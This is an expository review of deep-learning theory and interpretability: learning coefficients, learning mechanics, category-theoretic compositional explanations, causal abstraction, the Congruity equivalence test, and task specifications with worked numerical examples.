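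In the two-pixel layer with matrix rows (a, b) and (b, a), requiring (10, 4) to map to (3, −3) fixes both weights. The weights whose loss is below a small tolerance then form a small patch around one point, and dividing the tolerance by 100 divides the patch's area by 100. Requiring (5, 5) to map to (0, 0) fixes only a + b, so the acceptable weights form a strip, and dividing the tolerance by 100 divides the strip's width by only 10. If the area is proportional to the tolerance raised to the power λ, then λ is 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. This exponent is called the learning coefficient, and a smaller value means that more weights are nearly as good as the best ones.

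Bayesian learning trades the coefficient off against the loss. With n examples, it favours the region of weights with the smallest value of, approximately,

n·L + λ·ln n

where L is the lowest loss in the region. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, while region B has a loss of 0.08 and λ = 30. With 1,000 examples, A scores about 169 and B about 287, so A wins. With 10,000 examples, A scores about 1,092 and B about 1,076. The more accurate but more demanding solution has taken over, and the architecture is the same.

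Ordinary training is not Bayesian, so researchers treat the neighbourhood of the current weights as a small Bayesian model and estimate a local learning coefficient there. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes this approach and cites several studies in which it proved useful for real networks. The geometry can also help locate circuits. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) looks for directions in weight space that matter for only some inputs.

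### A proposed mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, which they call "learning mechanics". It starts from the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule. They want a mathematical theory that is based on first principles and makes predictions that experiments can check. It should describe training, hidden representations and final weights together, and be intuitive, useful and clear about where it stops working. It would mostly predict aggregate quantities, such as the loss, rather than individual weights.

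Learning mechanics has been compared to physics, and mechanistic interpretability, the search for features and circuits in trained networks, to biology. Interpretability researchers often assume that features are directions in activation space, that circuits occupy particular parts of a network, that each feature matters for only a few inputs, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. Learning mechanics should explain when these assumptions hold and why training produces such structures. Interpretability research would supply phenomena for the theory to explain, such as the waves in networks that learn modular addition.

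Simon and colleagues list several open problems: how to define a feature formally, how to develop a theory of natural data, what kind of simplicity networks are biased towards, and in what sense different models learn similar representations. They concede that, without help from interpretability, a mathematical theory of learning would be too low-level to explain what a feature means. They regard singular learning theory as an approach to the same goal with different tools.

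### Where algebra is enough, and where it isn't

In one known case, the algebra of an architecture does constrain its trained weights. Suppose two successive layers with weights p and q compute q·p·x. Doubling p and halving q leaves the function unchanged, and because of this symmetry, p² − q² stays constant when training follows the gradient in very small steps. If training starts at p = 2 and q = 1, p² − q² remains 3 whatever the data. If the data require an output of zero, training ends at p = √3 and q = 0. Similar laws hold for the symmetries of ReLU and attention layers. These laws restrict the path that training takes, but the data still determine which function it reaches.

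Huang and colleagues also start from something close to algebra, a language that defines what a transformer can express, but they have to add a learner that prefers simple solutions. Hahn and Rofin's theorem about the loss depends on magnitudes, such as how much attention dilutes one bit and how much layer normalisation amplifies it, though not on training data or an optimiser. A description of how layers compose can omit these magnitudes. The results on random weights require a probability distribution over the weights, and the neural tangent kernel requires starting weights and a small enough change in them during training. Any of these preferences must be combined with a particular network's training data to predict which function that network learns.

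## Can category theory describe the trained network instead of its design?

A category theorist could accept all of these limits and attribute them to the choice of subject. Gavranović and colleagues describe architectures, but category theory applies to anything that composes, including the particular functions that training produces. Once training has produced θ*, someone can draw a diagram of the functions inside the trained network and reason about that instead.

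The two-pixel layer shows what describing the trained network could add. With a = 1/2 and b = −1/2, the layer computes the difference d = x₁ − x₂, then outputs d/2 and −d/2, so its diagram needs only one wire in the middle. The averaging layer also needs only one, but that wire carries the sum. The copying layer needs two. All three layers have the same architecture, so the differences between their diagrams come from the weights.

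### Diagrams with learned boxes

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) make this idea precise in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* by defining a compositional model. Its syntax is a string diagram, in which boxes stand for processes and wires for the values that pass between them. The diagram doesn't specify what each box computes. A functor specifies this by mapping each wire to a space of values and each box to a function, which is usually learned. Because the functor preserves composition, it maps the whole diagram to the function that the assembled parts compute.

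An interpretation then attaches human concepts in two ways. The abstract interpretation names parts of the diagram, such as calling the middle wire of the difference-taking layer "contrast". The concrete interpretation names values and functions, so that d = 0 means "uniform" and a positive d means "left pixel brighter". The two must agree, so if training had produced the averaging layer, the label "contrast" would be wrong because the middle wire would carry the sum. The definition also specifies which variables a function acts on, so the same subtraction can mean contrast when applied to two pixels and profit when applied to revenue and costs.

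Such a model lets us explain outputs by calculation. Adding the same amount to both pixels leaves d unchanged, and everything after the middle wire depends only on d, so the output cannot change either. Tull and colleagues call this kind of argument a rewrite explanation. It relies on the learned box satisfying an equation, and someone must check that it does.

Almost any model, including a transformer, has a string diagram, but Tull and colleagues point out that a transformer's internal components usually come without an interpretation. Their examples of interpretable models, such as decision rules and causal models, have parts that had a meaning from the start. They leave open how to learn such structure from data.

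### What makes one explanation better than another

Gauderis and colleagues build on this definition in a May 2026 paper. They keep the trained function fixed and let the diagram change, because a network's layers need not match its units of computation.

Their first requirement is the agreement just described, written as

I_S = I_C ∘ ·

The map · sends each box in the diagram to its learned function, I_C explains the functions, and I_S explains the boxes. A label on a box is a guess unless I_C explains the function that the box learned. An explanation that leaves out the diagram covers what the model does but not how it does it.

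This condition still permits useless explanations, such as calling every box "a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore add compositional faithfulness, which requires that a reader be able to reconstruct each box's function from its explanation, to within some tolerance ε. A reader can do this from "subtracts the right pixel from the left" but not from "a mathematical function".

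The test can be strict or lenient, depending on the inputs used to measure the error. If both pixels always have the same brightness, "always outputs zeros" is a perfectly faithful explanation of the difference-taking layer. The tolerance also applies to each box separately, so errors can grow along the diagram. If a later box multiplies its input by 10, an error of 0.1 becomes 1.

To compare the lengths of faithful explanations, Gauderis and colleagues borrow a measure from the minimum description length principle in statistics, which counts the bits needed to write something down:

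total cost = L(D) + Σ L(f) + L_int

L(D) is the cost of the wiring and the sum is the cost of the functions in the boxes. Together they make up the representation cost. L_int is the cost of explaining those functions in human terms. A refinement replaces the diagram with another that computes the same function. The strict version requires each box to match its replacement, while a looser version requires only that the whole diagram match. A refinement is compressive if it does not raise the representation cost.

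### Untangling a small network

Suppose a network receives a shape score x₁ and a colour score x₂, and its two linear layers compute

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂
y₁ = 1.5h₁ + 1.5h₂ and y₂ = 2.5h₁ − 2.5h₂

All eight weights are nonzero, each hidden value mixes shape with colour, and each output is computed from both hidden values. But substituting the first line into the second gives y₁ = 3x₁ and y₂ = 5x₂. The network is equivalent to two independent blocks with one weight each, so the refinement reduces eight parameters to two.

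Whether the two blocks make the shortest description depends on how one counts. Gauderis and colleagues charge 16 bits for each box or wire and 8 bits for each weight in an example of their own. Here are the costs of three diagrams of the small network at that rate, and at 32 bits per weight:

| Diagram | Weights | Boxes and wires | Bits, at 8 per weight | Bits, at 32 per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
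| Two dense layers | 8 | 5 | 144 | 336 |
| One 2 × 2 matrix, with two zeros | 4 | 3 | 80 | 176 |
| Two independent blocks | 2 | 6 | 112 | 160 |

The diagram with the shortest description is a single box, which doesn't show the independence, if the weights are 8-bit, and the pair of blocks if they are 32-bit. The function is the same in both cases, so the preferred explanation depends on how many bits we count per weight.

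Gauderis and colleagues work through the example of a linear classifier with 64 input features that identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. Describing it as one matrix takes 256 weights and 2,096 bits. A diagram in which the animal and colour parts both take input from a shared hidden layer takes 208 weights and 1,824 bits. Cutting the wire from that layer to the colour part leaves 200 weights and 1,744 bits. The cut preserves the function only if the eight weights it removes had no effect, and knowing the architecture, which includes the wire, is not enough to determine whether they did.

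A shorter diagram may still be harder to understand, so the parsimony criterion accepts a compressive refinement only if it saves at least as many bits in the representation as it adds to L_int. In the last column of the table, splitting the matrix into blocks saves 16 bits, so the split may increase L_int by at most 16 bits.

Nobody has a good way to measure L_int. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives short descriptions to structures people find easy to understand, such as sparse ones. If shortening a description in this code never makes the explanation harder to understand, every compressive refinement meets the criterion. The difficulty is then choosing the code. They also cite a theorem that every efficiently computable function decomposes into a manageable number of parts with few inputs each, but knowing that such a decomposition exists does not provide a way to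 find it.

The framework does clarify the limits of existing methods. Studying attention heads one by one follows the architecture's own division into parts, but misses any computation spread across them. Transcoders, simpler substitutes for individual components, have to match each component separately, so they miss patterns that several components share. Attribution graphs only have to match the network's overall behaviour, but their parts need not correspond to anything in the original network. The paper does not analyse any trained network.

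### Causal abstraction as a commuting square

The interchange interventions that Méloux and colleagues used belong to a wider theory called causal abstraction. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a complicated one if interventions on the two have matching effects. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, write the matching condition as

τ ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ

Q_L is a question about the low-level model, such as what it outputs after someone sets certain activations. Q_H is the corresponding question about the high-level model, and τ translates low-level values into high-level ones. Applying Q_L and then τ must give the same result as applying τ and then Q_H. This condition has the same form as the equation for equivariance. A family of maps τ that satisfies it for every such pair of questions is called a natural transformation.

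In one of their examples, 99 voters decide on a petition, which passes with more than 49 votes. The high-level model replaces the voters with the vote totals of three groups of 33. This works because setting a group's total to 20 has the same effect on the outcome whichever 20 people vote yes. Recording only whether each group has a majority in favour would not work. Totals of 33, 16 and 16 pass the petition and totals of 17, 16 and 16 do not, although in both cases only the first group has a majority.

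The categorical form has some practical value. Lorenz and Tull show that several existing definitions of causal abstraction are cases of this one equation. It also led them to a stronger definition, in which each mechanism of the simple model must match a diagram of low-level mechanisms, though they leave open how often real abstractions satisfy it. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, independently arrived at a similar account. In their framework, an abstraction of an abstraction is also an abstraction of the original, so researchers could explain a network in stages and check each stage separately.

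Englberger and Dhami also use a looser kind of functor to represent superposition. When three concepts share two dimensions, for example, the possible settings of the concepts no longer correspond one to one with the possible activations. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Englberger and Dhami describe training one as a search for a natural transformation to a model in which the concepts are properly separated. This description specifies what the autoencoder should find, but the features still come from training it on the network's activations.

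Both papers are theoretical, and neither restricts τ enough to avoid the problem Sutter and colleagues raised, that flexible maps can match almost any algorithm to a network. Networks with distributed features require an invertible change of variables before the abstraction, and Lorenz and Tull allow this change to be nonlinear. A match is informative only with an added assumption about how networks encode information, which the commuting square does not supply.

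### Do two networks share an interpretation?

A researcher may want to know whether two networks work in the same way before knowing how either works. If a small model and a large one share an interpretation, studying the small one is enough. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all these networks, so their algorithm, Congruity, samples them:

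1. Make a variant of network A by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Check whether A's activations are closer to the variant's than to network B's, where "close" means that a linear map turns one set into the other with little error.
3. Do the same starting from B, and repeat many times.

If A and B share an interpretation, each network should be closer to its own variant about half the time, so the two fractions add up to about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, they add up to 2. The score is 1 minus the distance of this sum from 1, so it is near 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. However, unequal fractions such as 1 and 0 also give a perfect score. This could happen if B's variants differ from one another much more than A's do.

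Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on six transformers they had written by hand, so they knew the right answers. Each transformer checks whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva generated 100 variants of each program, and variants of the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

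Sun and Toneva then compared pretrained language models, using GPT-2 models and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Both families are transformers, so this difference would be hard to predict from a general description of the architecture. A few pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why.

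This is the largest test on trained networks among the proposals here, and its method uses causal abstraction but no category theory. It still requires looking inside the networks, since Sun and Toneva made variants of the language models using circuits that other researchers had already found. A high score on 200 sentences of one kind is also weak evidence about the rest of a model's behaviour.

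### Describing the task instead

Some category theorists would rather describe neither the architecture nor the weights. In a deliberately flippant post, the CyberCat Institute (2025) proposes string diagrams for objectives. The post treats a neural network as a variable that could be any function, and an objective as an equation that training tries to solve. An autoencoder, for example, consists of an encoder and a decoder that should satisfy

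dec(enc(x)) = x

*A Pattern Language for Machine Learning Tasks* (Fan, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024) develops the theory behind the post. It calls such an equation a task and investigates the idealised view that "tasks determine model behaviour". *DiagrammaticLearning* (2025) similarly treats many learning problems as searches for diagrams that commute, to describe training set-ups in which several models interact.

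The main demonstration by Fan and colleagues is a pair of networks called get and put, which read and change one attribute of an image. Training asks them to satisfy four rules:

- get reports the correct attribute.
- If put writes a new value, get then reads that value.
- Writing back the value that is already there changes nothing.
- Writing a new value and then the old one restores the original.

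The pair learned to change the colour of simple shapes and the value of handwritten digits while mostly keeping other properties. For photographs of faces, Fan and colleagues limited the put function to adding a vector to the image's internal representation. It could then produce intermediate smiles, although every training label was either "smile" or "no smile". These experiments tested trained networks but were small, and Fan and colleagues do not present the results as state of the art.

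Equations can have unwanted solutions. A CycleGAN is a pair of networks that translate between two kinds of image, such as photographs of horses and zebras, and translating an image there and back should restore the original. Fan and colleagues note that both networks could also flip the image left to right and still meet this requirement, because two flips cancel out. They argue that requiring two edits in a row to have the same effect as the last one alone excludes this solution.

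With only two kinds of image, the rule doesn't exclude a network that mirrors the picture whenever it changes the animal. Turning a horse into a mirrored zebra and back gives the original horse, and so does a single instruction to make the horse a horse. With a third kind of image, the rule could exclude this network, because going from horse to zebra to donkey gives an unmirrored donkey, while going directly from horse to donkey gives a mirrored one, which breaks the rule.

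The CyberCat Institute asks in its post why interpretability researchers study how a network works when they could specify what it should do. A description of the task does add information that a description of the architecture leaves out, but several functions can still fit both. The agents that ran past the coin had satisfied their training objective, and agents that went to the coin would have satisfied it too. Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory does not yet show how to work back from a trained model's behaviour to the tasks it solves.

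### Where the decomposition comes from

Categorical definitions state precisely what an explanation has to agree with, and they let researchers combine explanations of a network's parts. But they apply equally well to a network with random weights, which also has diagrams and refinements. To explain a particular trained network, researchers still have to choose the data and the measure of error, then search for a good diagram.

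Gauderis and colleagues expect tensor methods to help with the search. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, as a matrix is an array with two. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes a favourable case involving the gated linear unit, a common component of language models. This unit multiplies two linear functions of its input after passing one through a nonlinear step. Without that step, a single tensor with three indices describes the layer exactly, so researchers can analyse it from the weights alone. For example, a unit that multiplies x₁ + x₂ by x₁ − x₂ computes x₁² − x₂², and the tensor shows that the two inputs don't interact. A designer has to leave out the nonlinear step before training, which makes the learned function easier to analyse but doesn't determine what that function is.

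The survey also covers TensorLens, which writes an entire transformer as one tensor with four indices. The tensor is different for each input text. For 1,000 tokens and vectors with 1,000 entries, it would have a trillion entries, and we would still need to find a short explanation within it.

Searching one weight matrix at a time may also be a mistake. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) studies networks that learned modular arithmetic by grokking. Training changed the weights as a whole along only three to five directions, but the change within each matrix had full rank, so no individual matrix looked simple. The cost formula of Gauderis and colleagues adds up a separate cost for each box. If each box is a weight matrix, the formula misses a pattern that the matrices share, unless a refinement first produces a diagram that exposes it.

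The study describes these networks by their initial weights, a few directions and their coefficients, and calls this description dramatically compact. But each direction has one entry for every weight in the network, so five directions take about five times as many numbers to write down as the trained weights. The description is short only for someone who already has the directions.
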